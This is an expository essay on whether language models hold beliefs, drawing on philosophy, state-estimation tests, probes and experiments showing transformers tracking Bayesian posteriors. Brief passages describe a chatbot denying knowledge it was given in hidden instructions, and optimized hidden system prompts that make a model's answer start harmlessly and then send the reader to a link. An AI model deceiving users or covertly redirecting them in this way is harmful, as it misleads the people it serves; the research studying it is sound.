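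The reply is that what makes a state a belief differs from what makes it a good belief. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a person who holds contradictory beliefs with a toaster. The person is irrational because they violate norms of rationality that apply to them. Those norms don't apply to a toaster, so it isn't irrational. The patient is like the person with contradictory beliefs, so a bad score on an estimation test can't show by itself that a state isn't a belief.

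Most of the engineers' tests measure how good a belief is, not whether a state is one. A state can be a belief even if its average NEES is 3, which makes it overconfident, or if it moves twice as far as it should when evidence arrives. Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence the same way, as a norm that a believer can violate. Their definition of a model's degree of belief doesn't require the degrees for a claim and its negation to add up to one.

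But weaker versions of the same tests do seem relevant to whether a state is a belief at all. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that anyone who has a belief is obliged to revise it when there is strong evidence against it, and that nobody can be obliged to do what they can't do. She concludes that a state that can't change in response to evidence isn't a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein think this doesn't rule out language models, even though their weights stay fixed after training, because a model's activations, and therefore its answers, change in response to the text of a prompt. The patient would presumably pass too, by calming down after a more reliable test came back negative.

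Some minimum of accuracy may be necessary too. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this requirement with the principle of charity, which the philosopher Donald Davidson defended. To interpret a speaker of an unknown language, we have to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, at least about obvious things such as whether there are chairs in the room. Otherwise we couldn't work out what any of the beliefs are about. Similarly, if a decoded state predicts the truth about a subject no better than guessing and never changes with the evidence, we have little reason to call it a belief about that subject. No one has shown where the threshold should fall between this and perfect calibration, and there may be no exact threshold.

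### The radar tracker

The standard may also be too weak. A well-tuned radar tracker passes every test of consistency and updating, but few people would say that it believes an aircraft is approaching. Three families of theories give different answers about what it lacks, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted.

*Dispositionalists* hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps also to think and feel, in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's formula that believing P means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. For example, someone who wants to stay dry and believes it is raining will take an umbrella. A tracker that only draws dots on a screen has no desires and does very little. If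 engineers connect it to an autopilot that steers away from other aircraft, the combined system has something more like a goal, which its actions serve if the estimate is right. Some dispositionalists also require a believer to be disposed to have certain conscious experiences, which no estimation test could detect.

*Representationalists* require an internal state that represents what the system believes and plays the right role in its workings. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) describes this as probably the dominant view, although it favors dispositionalism. A tracker has internal states, its mean and covariance matrix, but they play a narrow role. A pilot who believes that another aircraft is ten miles away can combine this belief with what she knows about fuel, weather or the other airline's safety record. The tracker can combine its estimate only with more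 radar readings and its assumptions about motion.

The tracker's problem is that it applies its method of inference to only a short, fixed list of quantities, not that the method is too specialized. Millière and Buckner describe a distinction between computations that depend on particular contents, such as a network's learned link between certain pixels and the label "dog", and rules that work the same way for any content. The Kalman equations are of the second kind, since engineers use the same ones for positions and temperatures.

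*Interpretationists* judge whether a system has beliefs by its behavior. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as an agent with that belief. We gain little by treating a radar tracker this way, because we can already predict everything it does from its equations. The paper adds that an explicit internal representation might be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary. If it is sufficient, the radar tracker may have beliefs.

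One could also accept that the tracker has a belief in a very thin sense. Goldstein and Levinstein say something similar about Roomba robot vacuums, which may satisfy some of their conditions to some degree. That seems reasonable, but it makes "belief-like" a weak conclusion. For belief in the fuller sense that we apply to people, a good estimate also has to guide what the system does and combine with estimates about other things.

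Language models do much better than trackers on generality, since they can draw on almost any subject to answer a question. The action condition is harder for them to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat is instability. A small change in wording can produce very different behavior, which makes it hard to attribute lasting beliefs and goals to a model. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

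Coding agents have since strengthened the case that language models act, because they divide a large task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still regard the question as open. They note that users set the agents' goals, that the agents they describe keep no memory between sessions, and that an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training.

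### Four criteria for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for judging whether a state inside a language model is a belief. They start from two aims, that the state should play the role of a belief inside the model and that researchers should be able to learn something from measuring it. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the decoded beliefs should be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. This matters because there is little point in attributing beliefs to a model if true beliefs don't help to explain why it succeeds. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model might have read misleading text, but decided against it because reasonableness is harder to test and explains success less well.

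*Coherence* means that the beliefs should obey logic or the rules of probability, stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to combinations of sentences. A method that finds the model's beliefs about "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also find its belief about the two sentences joined by "and". Without coherence, we couldn't say what the model's view of the world is.

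*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method should work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is pragmatic. Researchers fit probes on questions with known answers, such as the locations of cities, but they most want to know what a model believes about questions whose answers they can't check. A probe that works only for cities wouldn't help them find that out.

*Use* means that the model should rely on the state to produce its output, because beliefs guide action. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers then alter its activations so that the probe classifies "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state.

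No criterion is enough by itself. For example, what is widely believed in the West may match the truth on every sentence in a data set and also be fairly coherent. Experiments on truth probes have run into this kind of problem. The table compares the criteria with the engineers' standards.

| Criterion | Closest estimation standard | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Small errors | Engineers also compare the errors with the reported uncertainty |
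| Coherence | The rules of probability | A filter obeys them by design; the criterion also covers rephrasing and combined sentences |
| Uniformity | None | Engineers build and test a filter for a fixed set of quantities |
| Use | None | A filter can pass even if nothing acts on its estimate |
| None, apart from a footnote on calibration | NEES, or Spiegelhalter's test for yes-or-no beliefs | Estimation adds a test of uncertainty |
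| None; the question of updating stays open | Bayes' rule, and tests on innovations | Estimation adds a test of change over time |

The test of uncertainty matters even for a belief that scores well on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein would measure the accuracy of degrees of belief with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Suppose one probe always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 and is right 90 percent of the time, while another always gives 0.999 and is right 92 percent of the time. The second has the better Brier score, 0.080 against 0.090, but anyone who relied on its 0.999 would be wrong 80 times as often as expected.

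Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in a footnote that calibration could be checked with claims whose truth no model could determine, such as the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. This would expose a probe that is confident about everything, but not one that gives 0.5 to such claims and 0.999 to the rest.

A system's probabilities can also be coherent at each moment and still be updated incorrectly. The filter that took every ring of a stuck alarm as new evidence made this mistake, even though its probabilities for "sound" and "faulty" always added up to one. A language model could do the same by counting a news article that only repeats an earlier one as new evidence.

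Herrmann and Levinstein leave updating out partly because philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about how they should fit together at one time. Hofweber and colleagues go further, arguing that Bayesian updating doesn't yet apply to language models because it is unclear what would count as evidence for them. They argue that people get evidence from perception or from what others tell them.

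That may be right about rationality, but the engineers' test requires much less. The probability of an observation only has to depend on the hidden state. If researchers know how a text was generated, they can calculate how each new word should change the estimate of that state and compare this with how the model's estimate changes. They can't tell from this comparison whether the model responded to a *reason*.

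### Degrees of belief from token probabilities

Hofweber and colleagues do think that models can have degrees of belief, or *credences*, and they propose a way to calculate them without a probe. They ask the model whether a claim is true and add up the output probabilities of every way of agreeing, and separately of every way of disagreeing. Then:

credence = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.1 and "no" 0.15, and the remaining 0.25 goes to replies that avoid the question. The formula leaves those replies out, so the model's credence is 0.6 / 0.75, or 0.8. Hofweber and colleagues accept that the formula fails for models that lie, because it measures only the belief a model reveals.

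They also argue that once training has made truth a model's aim, its credences ought to be coherent. Suppose its credence is 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in the negation. Changing these to 0.55 and 0.45 would reduce the sum of squared errors from 0.45 to 0.405 if the claim is true, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is false. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

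Keeling and Street reject the formula. If the remaining 0.25 in the example were the probability of "probably" instead of evasions, the formula would still give a credence of 0.8, even though "probably" expresses an attitude to the claim. They see no obvious way to combine a 70 percent probability of "yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably". Output probabilities also change when a question is reworded, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one wording.

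Other measures also have problems. When a model states its confidence, that statement is only one of many it could have produced. Researchers can instead ask many times and count the answers, but the counts depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. A model that says "yes" 80 percent of the time at the standard temperature of 1 will say it 94 percent of the time at 0.5 and 67 percent at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the standard temperature and sampling from all possible tokens. They add that even then nobody has explained why the counts should reveal a credence.

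Keeling and Street think that most researchers mean their talk of confidence literally. Researchers who want honest models distinguish measuring what a model believes from getting it to produce well-calibrated numbers, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. For the same reason, good calibration on the estimation tests doesn't establish that the numbers express the model's own confidence, though they are still useful to anyone who has to rely on them. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

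### Why internal methods need behavior

Herrmann and Levinstein decided to look inside models partly because models did so little. In 2024, they wrote that language models don't plan for the long term and only output probabilities for tokens. That no longer describes them well now that agents carry out long programming tasks, so there is much more behavior to study.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers need behavioral evidence. They worry mainly that a probe can't distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which means acting as if a claim were settled, whether or not one believes it. For example, a builder may plan as though a beam were weak while thinking it is probably sound. An accepted claim can influence output, appear across subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's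 standard. The difference shows only when circumstances change, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

Beliefs may also be fragmented, so that a person relies on one belief in one setting and a conflicting one in another. A probe fitted in a single setting would miss this. Friedman and Duede therefore want *severe tests* across many kinds of conversation and task, meaning tests that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They accept work on activations but think behavior should guide it. Borrowing a comparison from a well-known neuroscience paper, they say that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather.

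Behavior is ambiguous too, since the same action can come from different combinations of belief and goal. State estimation helps because it keeps the posterior separate from the decision. In the example of the robot at the door, higher stakes can change what the robot should do, but not the probability that the door is open.

Researchers could apply this to a language model by changing the stakes in a prompt while keeping the evidence the same. If the decoded number changes with the decision, the probe is probably measuring something closer to acceptance than to belief. The experiment needs care because mentioning the stakes can itself be evidence. People tend to talk about the consequences of a breakdown when they have some reason to expect one.

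## Choosing what the belief is about

A filter's belief is about a particular set of states, and it is right or wrong only under a particular model of how those states change and produce evidence. In the example of the sealed machine, the belief that the machine was sound was 0.33 just before the second alarm. If each alarm is a fresh reading, the correct belief after the second ring is 0.07. If the relay always sticks after the first ring, the second ring adds no evidence and the correct belief is still 0.33. Whether a stored value of 0.33 is correct after the second ring therefore depends on the model of the alarm.

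The update formula, which *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also uses for AI agents, can be applied only after someone has named the states and supplied the probabilities of state changes and observations. These choices are easy to skip with a language model, because a probe produces a number even if nobody has made them.

Suppose a prompt contains a school essay full of mistakes, which breaks off after "The capital of Australia is", and a probe reads 0.9 for Sydney and 0.1 for Canberra. These numbers may be a well-calibrated estimate of what the pupil wrote next, but they are badly wrong as an estimate of which city is the capital. Researchers can't say whether the model has passed or failed until they decide which of these the numbers are about.

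### Three candidates

The hidden state could be the state of the process that generated the text, the situation the text describes, or the settled facts about the world.

A text-generating process has hidden states, rules for moving between them and rules for emitting tokens. According to *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024), the activations of a perfect predictor should keep whatever information in the earlier tokens helps predict the next one. What that information is depends on the process. For flips of a single coin, the counts of heads and tails are enough, because their order doesn't matter. For a process that moves between hidden states, the posterior over the current state is enough.

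Here the prompt is the evidence about the current state, while training teaches the model the rules. Researchers who build the process that generates the tokens can compute the exact posterior after each one and run every test. Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text, so researchers have to make assumptions about it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) treats text as the product of hidden, discrete concepts that people can interpret. A posterior calculated from such an assumption is exact only if the assumption is true.

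Even complete statistics of the text would not determine the hidden states, because different generators can produce the same text. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) gives the example of the Bloch Walk, a process with four tokens. A model with one quantum bit of memory can generate it, but no model with a finite number of ordinary hidden states can. Conversely, *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (2025) notes that any process with a finite ordinary generator also has a finite quantum one. Researchers therefore have to specify which generator they are using, since it can't be determined from the text alone.

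The belief might be about the situation a text describes, such as the position of the pieces in a game or who committed the crime in a story. The prompt again supplies the evidence, but the strength of a clue depends on how writers choose what to mention. For example, a man running from the house at the start of a police report is a strong suspect, but at the start of a detective novel he is probably innocent. Researchers can compute an exact posterior only if they know both how such situations arise and how they lead to text, as they do for a simulated maze.

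Some described situations leave no uncertainty to test. In Othello, the moves so far determine the board, so the exact posterior gives the true position a probability of 1. The low error rate of the probes on Othello-GPT shows that its activations track the board, but not whether they would represent the right amount of uncertainty if some of the moves were missing.

A settled fact, such as which city is the capital of Australia, doesn't change, and a language model gets most of its evidence about it during training. Truth probes usually target the truth of single sentences, which mostly concerns settled facts. Computing an exact posterior requires the probability of the whole training text if Canberra is the capital and its probability if Sydney is, and nobody can calculate either.

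Researchers can still check whether the probabilities a model gives to the cities that might be a country's capital add up to one, and whether they are calibrated over many such facts. But the calibration result depends on which questions they choose. A model that always gives a country's largest city a 0.8 probability of being the capital will look overconfident on a list full of countries like Australia, Canada and Turkey, where the largest city is not the capital, and underconfident on a list without such countries.

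Testing how a model's belief about a fact changes requires new evidence, such as a guidebook quoted in the prompt. How much the belief should change depends on how reliable the guidebook is and whether it was already in the training data, in which case the quotation adds no new evidence.

| | Text-generating process | Situation described | Settled fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Which of three states the generator is in | Where a character left her keys | The capital of Australia |
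| Main evidence | The prompt | The prompt, read with general knowledge from training | The training data |
| Exact posterior | Yes, if researchers built the process | Only in games and simulations | No |
| Tests | All of them | All of them in simulations; otherwise mainly accuracy and calibration | Calibration over many facts, and coherence; updating only on evidence added to the prompt |

### From a machine to a belief

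After choosing a hidden state, we still need to say when a system's internal state counts as a belief about it. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) propose a precise condition in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They start with a *machine*, which is anything whose state changes when it receives an input. Its state is y, the input is s, and the state that follows is y′.

An observer then adds an *interpretation map*, ψ, which assigns to each state y of the machine a probability distribution ψ(h | y) over the hidden states h. The observer also adds a *model* of the world, κ. It gives the probability κ(h′, s | h) that a world in state h moves to state h′ and sends the machine the input s. The *consistency equation* ties these together. For a machine without randomness and a finite set of hidden states, it is:

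Σₕ ψ(h | y) · κ(h′, s | h) = ψ(s | y) · ψ(h′ | y′)

The left side is the probability, under the belief before the input, that the world moves to h′ and produces s. The right side multiplies ψ(s | y), the total probability of s under that same belief, by ψ(h′ | y′), the probability of h′ under the belief that the map assigns to the machine's new state. Dividing both sides by ψ(s | y) gives Bayes' rule. The equation therefore requires that the observer get the same belief whether they read the machine's old state and apply Bayes' rule or let the machine run and read its new state.

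The filter for the sealed machine satisfies the equation. Its state is the stored number, which starts at 0.8 and becomes 0.29 after the input, an alarm. For the hidden state "sound", the left side is 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.074, and the right side is 0.256 × 0.29, which is also 0.074 to three decimal places.

If an input arrives that the model gave a probability of zero, the equation doesn't limit the new belief, because Bayes' rule is undefined in that case. The equation's name can also mislead, because a machine can satisfy it without being consistent in the engineers' sense. The equation concerns how beliefs change and doesn't require errors to be as large as reported.

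Virgo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a machine that only counts. It stores two whole numbers, i and j, and we can start both at 1. An input of +1 adds one to i, and an input of −1 adds one to j. Nothing in the machine refers to coins or probabilities. But an observer can treat the inputs as flips of a coin, with +1 for heads, and treat the coin's unknown chance of heads, h, as the hidden state. The model is that the flips are independent and h never changes. The interpretation map assigns to the state (i, j) a distribution over h whose density is proportional to

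hⁱ⁻¹ · (1 − h)ʲ⁻¹

At (1, 1) the density is flat, so every chance of heads is equally plausible. When the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by h, which raises the first exponent by one. The machine moves to (i + 1, j), and the map assigns exactly this updated density to the new state. Tails works the same way, with 1 − h in place of h. After seven heads and three tails, the machine is at (8, 4), and the observer reads this as a chance of heads of about 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

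### Several interpretations of one machine

The observer could instead assume that only two coins are possible, one that lands heads 75 percent of the time and one that lands heads 25 percent of the time. Each head then triples the odds in favor of the 75 percent coin, and each tail divides them by three. The probability of the 75 percent coin depends only on the difference k = i − j, and equals 3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ). At (8, 4) this is 81/82, or about 0.988.

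This interpretation also satisfies the consistency equation at every step, but the two interpretations make different predictions. At (8, 4), the probability that the next flip is heads is 0.67 if the coin can have any bias and 0.74 if there are only two possible coins. At (104, 100), the coin is nearly fair under the any-bias interpretation, while the 75 percent coin still has a probability of 0.988 under the two-coin interpretation.

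The machine's workings give no reason to prefer either interpretation. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that something outside the machine might, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is probably the training objective. That objective is mainly to predict text, which gives researchers some reason to start with the text-generating process but doesn't rule out the other candidates.

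The equation does exclude some interpretations. A machine that stores only the difference k supports the two-coin interpretation, but not one in which it starts from a flat belief about an unknown bias. One head and one tail return it to k = 0, where the belief has to be flat again, but under Bayes' rule it should now peak in the middle.

In experiments on language models, the activations are the machine's state, the tokens are its inputs, and the probe is the interpretation map. A machine that keeps a full record of its inputs supports an interpretation for any model of the world, because the observer can assign each record the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Transformers are very close to being machines of this kind.

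Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard transformer with randomly initialized weights, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this property. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with the same activations. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from the activations at one layer by trying possible tokens at the first position until the activations match, then repeating this for each later position. In a test on the small model GPT-2, it exactly recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long.

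So for any hidden state and any model of the world, some map from activations to the exact posterior exists, at least for prompts that fit in the language model's context window. Such a map exists even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so its existence is no evidence of belief. Finding a map is informative when the map is simple, such as a linear probe, and works on prompts that weren't used to fit it. Nikolaou and colleagues also conclude that when a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing.

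At the other extreme, some interpretations attribute a belief that never responds to anything. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can attribute beliefs to any system that keeps its surroundings, or itself, within some desired range. A "belief" here is a set of possible states, without probabilities. The theorem covers even a doorstop, whose only belief is that the door is in one of the states from which it will stay open. This belief never changes. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change in complicated ways as clues come in.

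*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes another case, in which the attributed beliefs change over time but ignore all observations, and still obey the rules of Bayesian filtering. To show more than this, researchers have to show that the decoded belief depends on the evidence. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) extends the account to systems that act, where the chosen model of the world also has to include how each action changes the hidden state.

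### Well-formed beliefs about the wrong world

The consistency equation depends on the machine, the map and the model, but not on the actual world. A machine's beliefs can therefore change exactly as Bayes' rule requires and still be false.

Suppose the inputs to the counting machine come from a fair coin, but the observer uses the two-coin interpretation, which allows for only two coins, neither of which exists. In nearly half of all runs of 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least eight. The belief in one of the two coins is then above 0.9998, even though every step in reaching it was correct under the model.

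The engineers' tests can detect this because they compare predictions with what happens. When the belief is that extreme, the machine gives one side of the coin a probability of about 0.75, but that side comes up half the time, so the ratio of squared error to predicted variance averages about 1.67 instead of 1.

If the inputs strictly alternate between heads and tails, the ratio doesn't show that anything is wrong. Under the unknown-bias interpretation, the machine becomes increasingly certain that the coin is fair, and its predictions settle near 0.5, where the ratio is close to 1 whichever way the flips land. The whiteness test clearly fails, though, because each innovation has the opposite sign to the one before. The assumption that the flips are independent is wrong, and counting more flips can't correct it.

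A language model may be in a similar position when its prompt comes from an unfamiliar source. If it reads a detective novel as if it were a police report, its beliefs about the culprit could change in an orderly way and still be wrong. A researcher who compared those beliefs with the exact posterior for novels would find an updating error, while one who used the exact posterior for police reports might find perfect updating but poor accuracy in identifying culprits.

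### States that no data can reveal

Sometimes a belief fails to reach the truth because the evidence isn't enough to determine it. Engineers call a system *observable* if its outputs over time are enough to work out its state. Suppose the engineers using the sensor that always reads 5 meters too high know that it may have a constant offset, and want to estimate the offset as well as the object's position. If the object stays still and the readings average 13 meters, it could be at 13 meters with an offset of 0, or at 8 meters with an offset of 5, and more readings won't help them tell which.

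A good filter's estimate of the position stays uncertain here. Suppose its priors for the position and the offset have means of 10 and 0, each with a variance of 4. After any number of readings that average 13, its estimate of the position can't exceed 11.5, and the variance of that estimate can't fall below 2. The data wouldn't justify a much smaller variance.

Whether a state is observable also depends on how it changes. If a spring pulls the object halfway back to zero at every step, an object that starts at 13 with no offset gives readings of 13, 6.5 and 3.25. One that starts at 8 with an offset of 5 gives 13, 9 and 7. Without noise, two readings are now enough to determine both the starting position and the offset, because they supply two independent equations. In general, a linear system is observable if its outputs supply as many independent equations as there are unknowns. *When do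 World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) applies this condition to learned models that receive only a compressed, tokenized description of a physical system.

Text serves as a language model's sensor. If someone secretly swaps two fair coins at random and the prompt lists only the flips, no model can tell which coin is in use. If a story never mentions the color of a car and nothing in it depends on the color, the right belief about the color is the one that one would hold about any car in such a story. Low accuracy on questions like these is not a fault, but a confident decoded belief is a warning sign. Before scoring a probe, researchers should check that the text could have revealed the answer.

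### Observing the model

A chatbot's user has a separate problem of observability. The model's evidence about the world is the tokens of the prompt, while the user's evidence about the model is the tokens of the reply. Either problem can be easy when the other is hopeless. A researcher who sees every activation of a model reading about the secretly swapped coins still can't tell which coin is in use, and neither can the model. Conversely, a chatbot may have been given the location of a key in hidden instructions and tell the user that it doesn't know.

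Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025), in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, ask whether a user can reconstruct what happens inside a model from its output. They treat the model as a system whose state is its *window*, the most recent tokens it can process. At each step, the model computes activations from the window and picks a token, which is added to the end of the window while the oldest token drops out. If the window holds four tokens, after four steps it contains only tokens the user has already read. They prove the same for a window of any length, provided the model picks tokens by a fixed rule. A user who knows the starting prompt knows the window from the beginning, and one who also has the model's weights could rerun the model and obtain every activation.

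This transparency is modest, because recovering the window gives the user only a text, and recovering the activations gives only a list of numbers. To read a belief from either, the user still needs an interpretation map and a model of the world.

Even this fails when the provider puts a hidden *system prompt* before the user's text. Liu, Soatto and colleagues tried 100 single-token system prompts with GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B and compared outputs of up to 100 tokens. The largest group of system prompts that produced identical output contained 35 percent of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20 percent for LLaMA-2-7B. A user can learn more by choosing the question well. In a test of 1,000 system prompts on GPT-2, a user prompt optimized to tell them apart reduced the largest group to about 1 percent. These percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots with long system prompts, because the models are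 old and a single token may have little influence on a reply. But the experiments do show that the same words can come from different internal trajectories.

Such trajectories can also separate later. Liu, Soatto and colleagues optimized system prompts, made of vectors, not words, so that the output would at first match that of a harmless prompt and then change. In an example from an earlier version of the work, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), LLaMA-2-7B answers a question about the dangers of language models with the same opening sentence under both prompts, then under one of them sends the reader to a link.

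The guarantee can also fail for models that feed vectors, rather than words, back into themselves. Liu, Soatto and colleagues prove that some such models have internal trajectories that nobody could reconstruct from the output. Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, carries a separate internal state from token to token. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses the engineers' measures to assess how strongly each part of that state shows in the output.

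With an ordinary transformer, much of the information the user can't see is lost when the program picks a single token. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues to output probabilities, and sketches why different prompts almost surely give different next-token probabilities. Two system prompts that produce the same 100 words would then still give different probabilities, and a user who could see those probabilities in full could in principle tell the prompts apart.

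## Whether activations follow the correct posterior

When researchers design the process that generates a network's training text, they can compare the exact posterior after every token with the belief a probe decodes from the network's activations. They usually report the result as R², the share of the variation in the exact posterior that the probe reproduces. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a probe that does no better than always giving the average.

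### A process with three hidden states

This line of work began in 2024, when Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits a token, which matches the new state with probability 0.85.

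The ideal observer works like the filter for the sealed machine, but with three states instead of two. It starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state. If the first token is A, the probability of state A rises to 0.85. If the next token is B, the posterior becomes 0.36 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.05 for C.

Any such posterior is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token has its own fixed rule for moving the point, and the rule for token A squeezes the whole triangle toward corner A. Applying the three rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern made of ever smaller, distorted copies of itself.

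Shai and colleagues trained their network only to predict the next token. They then fitted a linear map from its final residual stream to the exact posterior, and the mapped activations formed the fractal. A map fitted on 20 percent of the input sequences also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors among the sequences, the map sent every activation to the center of the triangle. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it wasn't just a product of the network's design.

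However, a network could produce this pattern without representing anything beyond its prediction of the next token. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability that the current state is A, so the posterior and the next-token prediction contain the same information. Even so, the linear map wasn't guaranteed to exist, because a transformer's output layer only requires the logarithms of the token probabilities to be linear in the activations.

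For other processes, different posteriors can give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues describe a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. A reader who starts at an arbitrary point and sees 01 can tell that the random digit comes next, while one who sees 10 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both should give the next digit an even chance of being 0. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 for the first reader and has a 25 percent chance of being 0 for the second.

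To test such a case, they trained a network on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. There are 36 possible posteriors over the process's hidden states, and many of them share a next-token prediction. Distances between the decoded posteriors matched distances between the exact posteriors with an R² of 0.95, and matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. This is better evidence of a posterior than the fractal is. But the probe worked only when it read all the layers together, so the network may never represent the whole posterior in any single layer.

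Networks don't always keep such distinctions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) adapted models trained on Othello moves to new tasks, and found signs that the models group different board positions together when they allow the same next moves.

### How a transformer computes the posterior

A filter handles observations one at a time, while a transformer's attention combines all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does this in Mess3. The attention step starts from the long-run probability of 1/3 for each state. It then adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only evidence, with smaller corrections for tokens further back. The next step transforms the vector at each position separately and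 brings the result close to the exact posterior.

The intermediate sum can be overconfident. In one version of the process that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, each state persists with probability 0.7 and emits its own token with probability 0.6. After a long run of A's, the exact posterior for state A levels off at 0.82, but the sum of corrections levels off at 0.93. A researcher who probed the activations between the two steps could therefore find an overconfident belief even if the network's final belief was correct.

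### Several hidden variables at once

Real text depends on many hidden variables, and the size of a joint posterior over all of them grows quickly with their number. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. Three were Mess3 processes, and the other two were Bloch Walks, for which the probe's target is also a vector of three numbers. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only two each, or 10 in total.

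After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations. Linear probes recovered the belief about each process, and the five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. As in the original Mess3 experiment, each belief was equivalent to a prediction, here of its process's part of the next token.

Separate beliefs about each process lose no information as long as each token gives independent evidence about each process. The researchers broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. A random token carries no information about any of the five processes, so an observer who suspects that a token is random should discount it for all of them. This makes the five beliefs correlated, and separate beliefs can't record the correlation.

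The networks still represented beliefs separately early in training, although this made their predictions worse. When one token in five was random, their activations stayed close to that form. With more noise, the activations later spread into more dimensions. Keeping the beliefs separate resembles the filter in Forsling and colleagues' example, which gave two correct variances but left out the covariance. Probing one variable at a time wouldn't reveal the omission.

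### A variable planted in ordinary text

These experiments all used strings of arbitrary symbols. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) instead put a hidden state with known rules into text that looks like ordinary English. A teacher model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. As it wrote, a program added one of eight vectors to its residual stream, which slightly changed its choice of words. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features.

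The hidden state specifies which of the eight vectors is in use, and the states form a ring. At each token, the state stays the same with probability 0.95 or moves to each of its two neighbors with probability 0.025, so a state lasts 20 tokens on average.

The ideal observer uses these rules and the teacher's exact probability for each token under each of the eight vectors, so it can run the ordinary predict-and-update cycle. It assigns the highest probability to the true state 76.2 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Its accuracy is limited because a single token carries very little evidence, roughly enough to change the odds by 5 to 10 percent.

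Jerpelea then trained a "student" transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on only the text of the documents. A linear probe fitted on 4,000 new documents and tested on another 1,000 reached an R² of 0.49 at the best layer, and the state it rated most probable was correct 57.7 percent of the time.

Two control models help explain the student's R² of 0.49. The first learned from text that the teacher wrote without added vectors. Its R² was low, although its probe identified the state more often than chance, presumably because the eight features also occur in ordinary language. The second learned from text with the same eight vectors and the same persistence, but the state could jump to any of the other seven. On the ring documents, it reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52 percent. So a network can achieve most of the student's score without learning the ring, by recognizing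 each vector's effect on the text and pooling the evidence from nearby tokens.

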